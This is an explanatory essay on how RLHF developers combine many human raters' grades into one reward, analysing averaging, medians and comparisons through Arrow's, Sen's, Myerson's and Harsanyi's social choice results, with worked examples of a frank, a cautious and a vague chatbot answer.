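# Pooling many raters' grades into one objective for an AI system

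## What is being combined when many raters grade an AI system's answers?

Companies that build chatbots pay people to judge how good the chatbots' answers are, then train later versions to give more of the kind of answer that people judged well. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Many people do the judging, but training needs a single number for each answer, so the developer has to combine their judgments into one. Voting rules do the same job in elections, and researchers in social choice theory, the mathematical study of such rules, have been working out their strengths and faults since the 1950s.

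A *rater* is a contractor, a member of the public, or an AI model standing in for a person, who evaluates an AI system's answers. A *grade* is one rater's evaluation of one answer on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 4 or "poor" to "excellent". The table of all raters' grades for all answers is the *profile*, and any procedure that turns a profile into one score or one order of the answers is a *pooling rule*. Averaging the grades is a pooling rule, and so is discarding grades that disagree with the rest, even if the developer considers this data cleaning.

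### From grades to behaviour

Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, used leaked documents to describe how people grade answers for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Hundreds of contractors read real users' conversations, summarize what they think the user wanted, and then rate and critique a set of possible replies. Their instruction guide describes what an excellent reply looks like. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, confirmed to Cox that it uses human reviewers too. AI models now also do some of the rating. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says that the balance between human and AI ratings in the latest models is unknown, and that the leading companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

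The developer then fits a *reward model*, a function trained to read a question and an answer and predict one score. Training uses far more answers than people could read, so the reward model scores them in place of the raters. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) describe this step in unusual detail for a data set released by the chip maker NVIDIA. About 1,000 raters in the United States graded answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. At least three raters graded each answer, and two more did so if the first three differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness. The team kept the three grades that agreed most. It then fitted the reward model by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between the model's predictions and the grades.

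Finally, the developer trains the AI system itself to raise the reward. The system writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the system's starting point. For the idealized case, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the outcome in one line:

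new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × score)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and a larger β means a weaker penalty. When β is large, a small difference in score leads to a large difference in what the system writes.

RLHF is only part of what developers do to a language model after its initial training on text. As Lambert explains, they also train it to imitate good answers and to do tasks, such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Raters matter most for things no program can check, such as tone, tact and how blunt to be, and people can reasonably differ on these.

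### Five raters and three answers

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot whether their novel is ready to send to publishers, and the chatbot writes three candidate answers. A is frank, B is cautious and C is vague. Five raters grade each answer from 0 to 4.

| Answer | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Rater 5 | Average | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (frank) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
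| B (cautious) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3 |
| C (vague) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 |

The same grades can produce different winners depending on how they are combined. B has the higher average, 3.0 to 2.4, but A has the higher median (the middle grade once the grades are in order), 4 to 3. Ranking by the average is *score voting*, and ranking by the median, with a particular way of breaking ties, is *majority judgment*.

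The same five people's scores can produce a cautious chatbot or a frank one, depending on whether they are averaged or the median is used. If A and B are equally likely at the start and β is 1, the formula above makes B about 1.8 times as likely as A with averaging, and A about 2.7 times as likely as B with the median. With β at 5, the ratios are about 20 and 148.

The procedure that Wang and colleagues used would also favour A, although it looks like quality control. If the first three raters all give A a 4, those grades stand. If the first three grades include a 0, they differ by 4 points, so two more raters grade A and the procedure keeps the three grades that agree most, which are again the 4s. Either way, the two zeros are dropped and A enters the reward model's training data with a perfect score.

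### Grades, rankings and comparisons

Besides grades, a developer can collect rankings, which put the answers in order, or pairwise comparisons, which record only which of two answers a rater prefers. In the example, raters 1 to 3 rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst, and raters 4 and 5 rank them B, C, A. In pairwise comparisons, A therefore beats B by 3 to 2, A beats C by 3 to 2, and B beats C by 5 to 0.

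The rankings don't record the sizes of the gaps between grades. If the first three raters had given B a 2 and C a 1, and the last two had given A a 1, every ranking would be the same as before, but A would now have a higher average than B, 2.8 to 2.4. Even more information is lost when each rater makes only one comparison. Halpern and colleagues point out that a population with no real preference between two answers then looks the same as one split evenly between strong, opposite preferences, because each answer wins half the time in both.

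The same thing happens across questions. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, imagine one model that corrects a dangerous medical error on one question and another that has slightly better spelling and style on two others. The second model wins by two comparisons to one, although the medical correction might be worth 100 on a scale where each improvement in style is worth 0.2. They proved that no training method that uses only comparisons can always find the best model. To address this, they asked raters how much they would pay for the better answer in more than 25,000 pairs. The raters said this took roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than just choosing an answer. A reward fitted to these amounts predicted further amounts with 56 percent less squared error than one fitted to plain choices. Some of that advantage comes from the test itself, because only the first reward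 was fitted to the quantity it had to predict.

Even so, Lambert reports that developers commonly train on relative judgments. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer an answer on a scale of five or eight points, and developers then reduce the mark to a win or loss. One reason is that numbers are noisy and raters use the same scale differently. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) notes that ratings can be cheaper and easier to give, while a comparison has an unambiguous meaning but holds only relative information, and its usefulness depends heavily on which items the developer pairs. *HelpSteer* (2023), the predecessor of the NVIDIA data set, notes that the workload rises in proportion to the number of answers for grades, but with the square of that number for comparisons. Ten answers take ten grades, or 45 comparisons to cover every pair.

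Grades lose information too. A five-step scale forces ties between answers a rater could tell apart. It also doesn't guarantee that a 4 is twice as good as a 2, which is why Whitfill and Slocum asked for money amounts instead.

### The properties of a rule

The choice of rule matters just as much when raters give rankings. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 23 voters rank three candidates and three well-known voting rules produce three different winners. No rule is obviously correct, so social choice theorists study which general properties each rule has. Seven of these properties matter most for grades.

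| Property | What it requires | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anonymity | The result depends on the grades, not on who gave them | A's standing is the same whichever two raters gave it the zeros |
| Unanimity, or the Pareto condition | If every rater puts one answer above another, the pooled order does too | All five put B above C, so B must finish above C |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The pooled order of two answers depends only on what raters say about those two | New grades for C must not change which of A and B comes first |
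| Monotonicity | Raising a grade never lowers the pooled standing of the answer that received it | If rater 5 raises A from 0 to 1, A must not drop |
| Participation | A rater never gets a worse result by taking part honestly than by staying away | If A is ahead and a sixth rater who prefers A to B sends in honest grades, B must not win as a result |
| Consistency | Two groups that agree separately still agree when merged | If five raters in Leeds and five in Lagos each put B first, all ten together must put B first |
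| Strategy-proofness | No rater can ever get a result they like better by reporting something other than their honest view | Under averaging, rater 1 can report 0 for B and pull it down to 2.4, level with A, so averaging fails |

A developer may not want all of these properties. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that anonymity, which is standard in democratic elections, might be wrong for AI training if some raters are more experienced than others. Some combinations of properties are also impossible. Arrow's impossibility theorem, from 1951, shows that no non-dictatorial rule for pooling rankings of three or more answers into one order can satisfy both unanimity and independence.

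### When disagreement is more than noise

All this assumes that raters are like voters, but the usual account of RLHF treats them more like measuring instruments. Conitzer and colleagues describe the method as assuming that everyone's preferences reflect one true reward function, plus noise. Under that assumption, pooling grades is a way to estimate the function, and adding raters brings the estimate closer to the truth.

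That works well enough if the question is whether an answer gives the right boiling point for ethanol, but it fits answer A badly. No rater gave A anything near 2.4, and if the raters differ over how frank a chatbot should be, asking a thousand more people like them would only measure the split more precisely. Whoever fits a single score to A has decided how much the two objectors count against the three admirers. Halpern and colleagues' central argument is that once raters inherently disagree, fitting a reward goes beyond statistical estimation and aggregates their preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same point about comparisons. Pooling them produces a score that depends on which comparisons the developer sampled, how the developer modelled the labels, and which loss function the training minimized, rather than a neutral human preference. The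 standard choice, the Bradley-Terry model, comes close to ranking answers by their Borda score, which comes from an 18th-century voting method.

One can object that raters are not voters. OpenAI's contractors work from a guide, and nobody elected them. Whitfill and Slocum treat the developer's preference as the one to satisfy, and so conclude that they do not face a social choice problem. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the philosopher Coyne (2026) separates three roles that raters might have. They may extend the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time for, so that disagreement is noise and the developer can overrule them. They may supply evidence. When the evidence concerns a fact, following the majority can make sense, but when it concerns what a community thinks, the finding is how the raters' views divide. Or they may have some authority to decide, like a small legislature,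 which makes pooling a question of fairness. Coyne thinks raters can have that authority only if they are a random or representative group and the developer has agreed to be bound by their decisions.

Most paid raters today do seem to lack such authority. But the objection counts more against the democratic language than against the use of social choice theory. A developer who sees raters as extensions of the company still has to combine grades of 4, 4, 4, 0 and 0 into one number, and still has reason to reject a rule that could rank C above B when all five raters rank B above C.

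It is harder to say how much real disagreement is noise. In the data that Wang and colleagues collected, agreement on helpfulness started at 0.465, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. It rose to 0.706 after the team clarified its guidelines, removed raters who often disagreed with others, and kept only the three closest grades. It reached 0.791 after the team dropped about 10 percent of the samples because their remaining grades were too far apart. Some of the early disagreement was evidently confusion about the instructions. But several of these steps raise agreement by deleting disagreement, so we can't tell from the figures how much was confusion and how much was a difference in values, and the team acknowledged that raters can differ out of individual preference. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a later data set of comparisons, also kept strongly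 contested samples out of reward-model training, on the grounds that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something. The reward model will still score answers to contested questions, using what it learned from other samples.

### Where the likeness to an election ends

An election has a short list of candidates, and social choice theory usually assumes that every voter has a view on all of them. Dai and Fleisig (2024) point out in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that in RLHF each rater sees only a small share of the answers, and only a few raters see any given answer. In the NVIDIA data, 3.41 of about 1,000 raters graded each answer on average, so most of the profile is blank. Wang and colleagues mention that the same raters rarely graded the same set of answers.

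Missing grades make the result depend partly on chance. Suppose that only three of the five raters, drawn at random, grade answer A. There are ten possible trios. The average puts A above B's score of 3 in only one of them, the one where all three raters give a 4. The median puts A first in seven trios and B first in the other three. With all five raters, each rule gave a definite winner, but now the winner also depends on which three were drawn.

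The other difference is that a reward model has to score answers nobody has graded, whereas an election only has to rank the candidates who stood. The model must also generalize to new questions and to the views of people who never rated anything. Dai and Fleisig treat this generalization as a separate problem from pooling, and wrote in 2024 that RLHF research had worked almost exclusively on it and neglected pooling. They also restate the properties to account for it. Their version of unanimity covers the whole population and every possible answer. If everyone would prefer one answer to another by more than some margin, its score must be higher by more than that margin, even if no rater ever saw either answer. This is much harder to check than the ordinary version because it depends on preferences that nobody has recorded.

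It also makes each pooled grade matter more. If the chatbot later writes a new answer D, as frank as A, the reward model's score for D will probably depend largely on what it learned from A and similar answers. Scoring A at 2.4 or at 4 therefore affects how the system treats frankness in conversations that none of the five raters will read.

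## Does Arrow's impossibility theorem apply to grades?

Arrow's theorem is about raters who rank answers. Whether it also applies to raters who grade them depends more on whether they mean the same thing by each grade than on the formula that pools the grades. If they do mean the same thing, the theorem does not apply, and the average and the median both meet all of Arrow's conditions. But if each rater uses the scale in their own way, the grades hold no more usable information than rankings do, and the impossibility returns.

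### What Arrow proved

The economist Kenneth Arrow, then a graduate student, took a fixed group of people and a fixed set of options and looked for a rule that turns the people's rankings into one pooled ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their modern form. With raters and answers in place of people and options, they are:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of rankings, including rankings with ties.
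- *Ordering*: the result always runs from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never in a circle.
- *Unanimity*: if every rater strictly prefers one answer to another, the pooled ranking puts it higher.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the pooled order of two answers depends only on how raters rank those two.
- *No dictator*: there is no rater whose strict preferences the pooled ranking follows every time, whatever the other raters prefer.

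Arrow proved that no rule meets all five when there are three or more answers. With only two answers, majority vote meets them all.

With three answers, majority vote on each pair can produce a cycle, as the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in the 18th century. Suppose rater 1 ranks the answers A, B, C from best to worst, rater 2 ranks them B, C, A, and rater 3 ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

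Other rules that treat all raters alike and all answers alike fail too. Independence means that such a rule can compare two answers only by how many raters prefer each, so it must settle every 2-to-1 split the same way. If the majority always wins, the rankings above produce a circle. If the minority always wins, they produce the same circle in reverse. The only other possibility is to call every 2-to-1 split a tie, which fails when the raters' rankings are A, B, C; B, A, C; and A, C, B. A ties with B and B ties with C, so A would have to tie with C, but all three raters put A above C, and unanimity requires A to finish above C. Arrow's full proof also covers rules that treat raters or answers unequally, and it shows that only dictatorships meet the other four conditions.

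Most voting rules for rankings violate independence. In the Borda count, an answer earns points for its place in each ranking, for example four for first place down to one for fourth. If one rater ranks four answers A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D, then B wins by 11 points to 10. If the first rater then moves B to last place, B drops to 9 points and A wins, even though no rater has changed their mind about which of the two is better.

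People disagree about how bad it is for a rule to violate independence. The encyclopedia entry reports an argument against independence by the political theorist Gerry Mackie, who used the 2000 US presidential election as an example. Independence forbids using voters' opinions of Ralph Nader to decide whether they collectively preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush, although Nader was on the ballot and his place in people's rankings might well be informative. The political scientist Iain McLean argued, however, that a rule without independence is easy to manipulate. In the Borda example, the first rater could have moved B to last place on purpose.

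### Why grades escape

A rater who gives A a 4 and B a 3 ranks them in the same order as a rater who gives A a 4 and B a 0. Arrow's framework uses only the rankings, so it treats these two raters' views of A and B as identical, but a rule for grades can use the difference. For a rule of this kind, independence means that the pooled order of A and B stays the same as long as every rater's grades for A and B do.

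The average and the median meet this condition because each computes an answer's score from that answer's own grades. In the novelist example, A has an average of 2.4 and a median of 4 whatever grades the raters give C. The other conditions hold too. The scores are numbers, so the ranking can't run in a circle. If all five raters grade B above C, B has the higher average and the higher median. No rater is a dictator, because if one rater gives A a 4 and B a 3 while two or more others do the reverse, both rules rank B above A.

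*A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking* (Balinski and Laraki, 2007), the article that sets out majority judgment, proves a more general result about rules that give each answer a pooled grade. Such a rule treats all raters alike and all answers alike, and respects unanimity, monotonicity and independence, if and only if it applies one well-behaved function to each answer's grades separately. The average, the median, the lowest grade and the highest grade are all such functions, so Arrow's conditions give no reason to prefer the median to the average.

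Late in life Arrow accepted that grades were a real alternative. In a 2012 interview quoted in the encyclopedia entry, he described voters sorting candidates into classes such as good and bad, and said this was "not included in my theorem".

Grades avoid Arrow's impossibility result only under a weaker independence condition than the one for rankings. With the novelist's five raters, small changes in the grades can put A ahead of B on average, 2.8 to 2.4, while every rater still ranks the two as before. Arrow's original condition forbids this, but the version for grades allows it because the sizes of the gaps between grades are taken as information about how much people prefer one answer to another.

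### Sen's extension: numbers with private scales

Arrow deliberately left out how much each person prefers one option to another, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility, a quantity in that person's mind, to another's. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen extended the framework so that each person could submit numbers, and asked what difference the numbers made if people's scales could not be compared.

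Thermometers are a useful comparison. Celsius and Fahrenheit both measure temperature, but they have different zeros and different units, so averaging a reading of 20 from one with a reading of 68 from the other is meaningless. Suppose each rater is like a thermometer with an unknown scale of its own. Then for any rater we could replace every grade *x* with

*a* × *x* + *b*, where *a* is greater than 0,

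without changing what the rater has told us. Each rater can have a different *a* and *b*. A rule that uses only real information has to give the same order of answers before and after any such replacement. Sen proved that no rule of this kind meets Arrow's conditions when there are three or more answers.

Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, give a short argument that shows why. Independence means that the comparison of A with B can use only each rater's grades for those two options. A straight line can pass through any two points, so some choice of *a* and *b* turns any pair of unequal grades into any other pair in the same order. For example, *a* = 4 and *b* = −12 turn a 4 and a 3 into a 4 and a 0. The comparison therefore can't depend on the size of the gap between a rater's two grades, only on their order, which is the situation that Arrow's theorem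 covers.

In the example, B's average grade is 3.0 and A's is 2.4. If we apply this replacement to raters 1 to 3, A's grades are still 4, 4, 4, 0 and 0, but B's become 0, 0, 0, 3 and 3, so A leads by 2.4 to 1.2. If the raters' scales are private, the two tables contain the same information, and there's no reason to prefer one table's winner to the other's.

### How much do grades need to have in common?

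Several cases lie between private scales and a fully shared one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines each by which changes to the numbers should leave the result unchanged. The more of a scale the raters share, the fewer such changes there are, and the more pooling rules become possible.

| What means the same for every rater | What should make no difference | Rules that become possible |
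| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Stretching or shifting each rater's grades separately | Only dictatorships |
| One dividing line, such as acceptable or not | Stretching each rater's grades separately, with the line fixed | Counting the raters who put an answer below the line, with one rater breaking ties |
| Levels: one rater's 3 is better than another's 2 | Stretching everyone's grades in the same way, even unevenly | The median, the lowest grade, the highest grade |
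| Differences: one point is the same amount for everyone | Multiplying all grades by one number, and shifting each rater's grades separately | The sum or average |
| Levels and differences | Multiplying all grades by one number and shifting them all equally | The median, the lowest or highest grade, and the average |

The median and the average each require an assumption that the other does not. Suppose the developer changes the numbers attached to the five grades from 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 to 0, 1, 4, 9, 16, which keeps their order. A still has the higher median, 16 to 9, but it now also has the higher average, 9.6 to 9, where before its average was lower. Anyone who averages grades therefore has to assume that the gap between the top two grades has a definite size relative to the other gaps.

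Unlike the average, the median can pick a different winner when one rater grades every answer more harshly by the same amount. Suppose rater 1 takes two points off every answer, so that A gets 2, B gets 1 and C gets 0. The averages for A and B both fall by 0.4, so B still leads by 0.6. But A's median falls from 4 to 2 while B's stays at 3, so B now wins on the median too, even though rater 1 still prefers A to B by one point.

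A harsh rater can still skew the comparison of averages, though. The two lost points cancelled out because rater 1 graded both answers. If rater 1 had graded only A, the harshness would have lowered only A's average. With data like NVIDIA's, where different raters graded different answers, averaging works only if raters agree on levels as well as on differences.

Theorems collected by Blackorby and Bossert show that some of these assumptions allow few rules. If only levels are comparable, and the rule must treat raters alike, respect unanimity, and not jump when grades change slightly, then it has to rank answers by the grade in one fixed position, such as the lowest, second lowest or middle grade. If both levels and differences are comparable and there are at least three raters, only the sum satisfies two further requirements. An answer must move ahead if some raters raise its grade and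 nobody lowers it, and raters who give two answers the same grade must not affect which of the two comes first.

The median breaks the requirement about equal grades. Suppose one rater gives answer A a 4 and answer B a 3, and another gives A a 0 and B a 1. A has the higher median, 4 to 3, if a third rater gives both answers a 4, but B has the higher median, 1 to 0, if the third rater gives both a 0.

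How comparable raters' grades are probably depends on what they are grading. According to the encyclopedia entry, welfare is easier to compare between people if it consists of resources or abilities than if it is a private feeling. By the same reasoning, two raters who count factual errors in an answer are more likely to share a scale than two who grade how much they enjoyed reading it.

### Relative grading

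Raters can also change their scales from one task to the next. A rater who sees several answers together, as OpenAI's contractors do, may well give the best a high grade and the worst a low one, however good or bad they all are. Suppose, as an extreme case, that each of the five raters gives a 4 to their favourite answer on the screen, a 0 to their least favourite, and grades the others in proportion to where they fall between those two.

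| Answers on the screen | Raters 1 to 3 | Raters 4 and 5 | Averages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | A 4, B 0 | A 0, B 4 | A 2.4, B 1.6 |
| A, B and C | A 4, B 2, C 0 | A 0, B 4, C 2.7 | A 2.4, B 2.8, C 1.1 |

A beats B when raters see only those two answers, but adding C puts B ahead of A, even though C finishes last and no rater has changed their opinion of A or B. The order changes because B is now halfway between the best and worst answers for the first three raters, so their grade for B rises from 0 to 2.

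Independence fails here because the raters considered C when grading B, although B's average still depends only on B's grades. In the terms of Sen's extension, each rater has reset their zero and unit to fit the answers in front of them.

The median keeps A ahead in both rows, by 4 to 0 and then 4 to 2, but in other cases the order can change. When raters use the full scale to grade only two answers, each rater gives a 4 to one and a 0 to the other, so the average and the median both give the same result as a majority vote. If the three raters with the circular rankings graded this way, A would beat B, B would beat C, and C would beat A. Any order that a rule produced when the raters saw all three answers together would contradict at least one of those results.

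### Can a shared language fix the meaning of a grade?

Balinski and Laraki think raters can avoid this by using grades with fixed meanings. They argue that a grade differs from a preference. A wine judge may dislike a wine and still grade it highly for its merits. In a later book they give the example of left-wing voters in the 2002 French presidential election, who would have hated to see Jacques Chirac beat the Socialist Lionel Jospin but were delighted when he beat the far-right Jean-Marie Le Pen. But they would probably have graded Chirac "acceptable" or "poor" whichever opponent he faced.

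On this view, raters who know what "good" means will give B the same grade whether or not they also see C, so independence holds in practice as well as in the formula. Balinski and Laraki read Arrow's theorem to mean that "without a common language, there can be no consistent collective decision".

Balinski and Laraki's reasoning counts against asking raters for points and adding them up. If nobody has explained what a 3 means, raters will probably work it out from the other answers they see, and the total then only appears to escape Arrow's theorem. But the same is true of the median of unexplained points, and Balinski and Laraki's own theorem covers the average. The undefined scale is therefore more of a problem than the addition. Addition also has its own difficulty, because defining "good" and "excellent" in words doesn't establish how far apart they are.

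Morreau (2016), in *Grading in Groups*, doubts that a shared vocabulary is enough. Two raters can use the same words and agree on the order of the grades, but still draw the line between "good" and "excellent" in different places. In Morreau's example, two examiners mark tests out of 100 and convert the marks to letters. Mr. Easy gives a B for anything from 60 up, while Ms. Measly requires at least 85 for a B and may give a D for marks as high as 65.

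| | Mr. Easy | Ms. Measly | Average mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jack | 63, a B | 88, a B | 75.5 |
| Jill | 89, a B | 64, a D | 76.5 |

Anyone who sees only the letters will choose Jack, who has two Bs while Jill has a B and a D, but the examiners' own marks slightly favour Jill.

Morreau calls a grading rule *sound* if its ranking is certain to match the one we would get by combining the raters' exact opinions, given what we know about where they draw the lines between grades. Sound rules can exist if all raters draw these lines in the same known places. In one example, two raters can award only A, C or F, and the pooled grade is the midpoint, so an A and a C give a B. If each of the five letters covers a fifth of the range of merit, the average of the raters' exact opinions always falls within the range of the pooled letter.

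But if we know nothing about where any rater draws the lines between grades, we can learn only how each rater ranks the answers from the grades, because any exact opinions in the same order could have produced them. Morreau used Arrow's theorem to prove that, with three or more items, no rule can be sound if it accepts every combination of rankings, always gives a complete order, respects unanimity and has no dictator. The proof assumes that the method for combining exact opinions satisfies independence.

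That is an extreme case, and Morreau doesn't claim that real raters are so unpredictable. Small panels can train together, discuss hard cases and use checklists, an advantage grades have over private feelings. Morreau's main target is the proposal to use grades in national elections, where millions of voters can't be trained. Even there, the effects of harsh and lenient voters might cancel out. Morreau knew of no study of how often differences in thresholds lead to wrong conclusions.

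In *Supergrading*, Morreau (2019) found an advantage in raters having different standards. If one rater passes anything above 50 and another only things above 80, their combined verdicts sort items into three classes, whereas two raters with the same pass mark would produce only two. The method lets raters use different scales, so it drops the assumption that "good" means the same thing to everyone.

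People who rate AI answers fall somewhere between a panel of examiners and an electorate. They share a grading guide, but there may be hundreds of them, and too few grade each answer for harsh and lenient raters to cancel out reliably. Training a reward model on thousands of answers may even out some of these differences, as long as harsh and lenient raters grade a similar mix of answers.

It also helps if the same people grade several answers. Raters 4 and 5 gave B a 3 and C a 2, just as the others did, so general harshness can't explain the 0s they gave A. If they had graded only A, we couldn't have told whether they had a low opinion of frankness or usually gave low grades.

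### What the theorem means for AI objectives

Arrow's theorem matters most to developers who fit their reward models to comparisons, which *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes as the typical practice. No rule that uses only each rater's order of preference can satisfy all of Arrow's conditions, however much data they collect.

The rule can still work on some questions, because Arrow required a rule to handle every possible combination of rankings, and some combinations cause no trouble. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority vote never runs in a circle if the number of voters is odd and the options lie on a line, with each voter having a favourite point and liking options less the further they are from it in either direction. The five raters' rankings fit this pattern on a line from frank through cautious to vague, and majority vote puts A first, then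 B, then C. Circles become possible when raters care about several qualities at once and weigh them differently.

Some descriptions of the theorem in the AI literature are broader than what Arrow proved. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) first calls Arrow-style results "suggestive but not directly dispositive" for RLHF, but then presents them as warnings that no pooling rule will satisfy every desirable condition at once. As a description of Arrow's theorem, this is correct for rankings but too strong for grades with a shared meaning, because the average and the median satisfy all of Arrow's conditions. Other theorems set other limits, such as the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem on dishonest voting. It would be a bigger mistake to conclude from Arrow's theorem that no AI system can serve people who disagree, or that every training objective secretly reflects one person's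 wishes.

The theorem also assumes a fixed list of options and a single ranking as the result, and training an AI system involves neither. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) notes that the options are settings of a model's many parameters, which makes the classical results hard to apply. It proves that one such setting can have the same expected effect on people as picking a person at random and following that person's preferences. Nobody is then a dictator in Arrow's sense, because nobody gets their way every time. Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model can have a good property that the system trained on it lacks.

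Meeting Arrow's conditions also doesn't make a rule fair. Ranking answers by their lowest grade meets all five conditions, yet a single 0 can put an answer at the bottom even if every other rater loves it. In the example, this rule puts A last, behind even the vague answer C. Ranking answers by their highest grade also meets all five. It puts A first, and would still do so if four of the five raters had given A a 0.

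## What does averaging the grades guarantee, and what does it break?

Score voting, also called range voting, ranks answers by their average grade. Arrow's conditions don't single out this rule, but it is predictable in several useful ways because each rater contributes to the result separately. Averaging also makes the result depend on the number assigned to each grade, and it lets a few strong opinions outweigh many weak ones.

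### Adding up differences

If every rater grades every answer, ranking by the average gives the same order as ranking by the total. The gap between two totals is the sum of the gaps in the raters' own grades:

A's total − B's total = sum over all raters of (grade for A − grade for B)

In the novelist example, subtracting B's grade from A's gives 4 − 3 = 1 for each of raters 1 to 3 and 0 − 3 = −3 for each of raters 4 and 5. The differences sum to −3, so B leads by 3 points in total, or 0.6 on average.

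As long as the grades are honest and don't depend on which other answers are on the screen, most of the rule's properties follow from this equation:

- *Unanimity*: if every rater grades B above C, every gap favours B. In fact it is enough for one rater to do so while the rest give the two answers equal grades.
- *Independence*: the grades for C don't appear in the comparison of A with B.
- *Monotonicity*: if rater 5 raises A from 0 to 1, A's average rises from 2.4 to 2.6 and no other average changes.
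- *Participation*: a sixth rater who grades A above B adds a positive gap, which can only help A against B.
- *Consistency*: merging raters in Leeds with raters in Lagos adds their two sums together. If both sums favour B, so does the merged one.

Participation and consistency also require each rater to grade all the answers being compared. Suppose raters in Leeds are generous and mostly see answer Y, while raters in Lagos are harsh and mostly see answer X.

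| Raters | Grades for X | Grades for Y | Average for X | Average for Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leeds | 4 | 4, 4, 3, 3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Lagos | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Both | 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4, 4, 3, 3, 0 | 1.6 | 2.8 |

X has the higher average in each city, but Y has the higher average overall. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Participation can fail in a similar way. Suppose a sixth rater would give A a 2 and B a 0. This rater prefers A, but if they see only A, their 2 lowers A's average from 2.4 to 2.33. Both problems can occur in data sets where three or four people grade each answer.

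### Why consistency leads to sums

Consistency is a demanding property for rules that use rankings. In the 1970s John Smith and Peyton Young showed that if such a rule is consistent, treats all voters alike and all options alike, and meets a continuity condition, it must give a fixed number of points for each place in a ranking and add the points up. The Borda count is one example.

Grades are not rankings, so this result doesn't cover them, but Myerson (1995), in *Axiomatic derivation of scoring rules without the ordering assumption*, extended it to any finite set of possible ballots. With five grades and three answers there are 125 possible ballots. Myerson considered rules that take the number of ballots of each kind and pick one or more winners, and set three conditions:

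- *Reinforcement*: if two groups of voters have any winners in common, the winners for the merged group are exactly those common winners. This is consistency for rules that pick winners.
- *Overwhelming majority*: if we add enough copies of one group to another group, every winner for the merged group must be a winner for the copied group.
- *Neutrality*: the rule treats all options alike.

Any rule that meets all three is a point-summing rule. Each possible ballot gives each option a fixed number of points, and the options with the highest total win.

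The overwhelming-majority condition serves as a continuity requirement. It excludes, for example, a rule that adds up grades and breaks ties by counting top grades. Under that rule, a million raters could leave A and B tied on points, with A winning on top grades, and one more rater could make B win by grading B above A.

Myerson also described reinforcement in terms of changes to grades. Suppose some raters change their grades, and this helps B against A. If the rule satisfies reinforcement, the same change can never help A against B, whatever grades the other raters give. Any rule with this property also satisfies reinforcement, provided that all options tie when nobody votes.

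The theorem does not determine how many points a ballot gives each answer. A rule that gives one point to each rater's highest-graded answer also sums points, and in the example it picks A by 3 to 2. That rule breaks independence, because a new grade for C can take a rater's point away from A. If we also require independence, the points an answer receives can depend only on its own grades. Macé (2015) notes in *Voting with Evaluations* that Balinski and Laraki themselves derived point-summing rules for grades from a version of consistency.

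So a developer who wants both consistency and independence has strong reason to combine grades by adding up points. They still have to choose how many points each grade is worth, since "excellent" could count for 4 or 10.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi argued for adding up people's utilities. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025), a paper on training language models, relies on this argument and takes the population's average utility as the target. Hillinger's *Utilitarian Collective Choice and Voting* uses derivations of this kind to support voting systems that add up scores.

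Harsanyi's argument is about gambles, which suits chatbots well, because a chatbot writes different answers with different probabilities. It has three premises:

- *Individual rationality*: each person's preferences between gambles follow expected utility. We can attach a number to each outcome so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher probability-weighted average.
- *Collective rationality*: the pooled preferences follow expected utility too.
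- *Pareto*: if everyone is indifferent between two gambles, the pooled preferences are as well, and if everyone prefers one gamble, so do the pooled preferences.

The pooled utility of any outcome is therefore a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect how outcomes are ranked.

A case with two people shows why the pooled value must be a weighted sum. Suppose answer P is worth 4 to Ann and 0 to Ben, Q is worth 0 to Ann and 4 to Ben, and R is worth 2 to each. A chatbot that writes P half the time and Q half the time has an expected value of 2 for both people, the same as a chatbot that always writes R. Ann and Ben are indifferent between the two chatbots, so by the Pareto premise the chatbots must have the same pooled value. By collective rationality, the pooled value of the mixture is halfway between the pooled values of P and Q, so the pooled value of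 R must be too. The same reasoning applies to every other mixture, and only a weighted sum satisfies all the resulting constraints.

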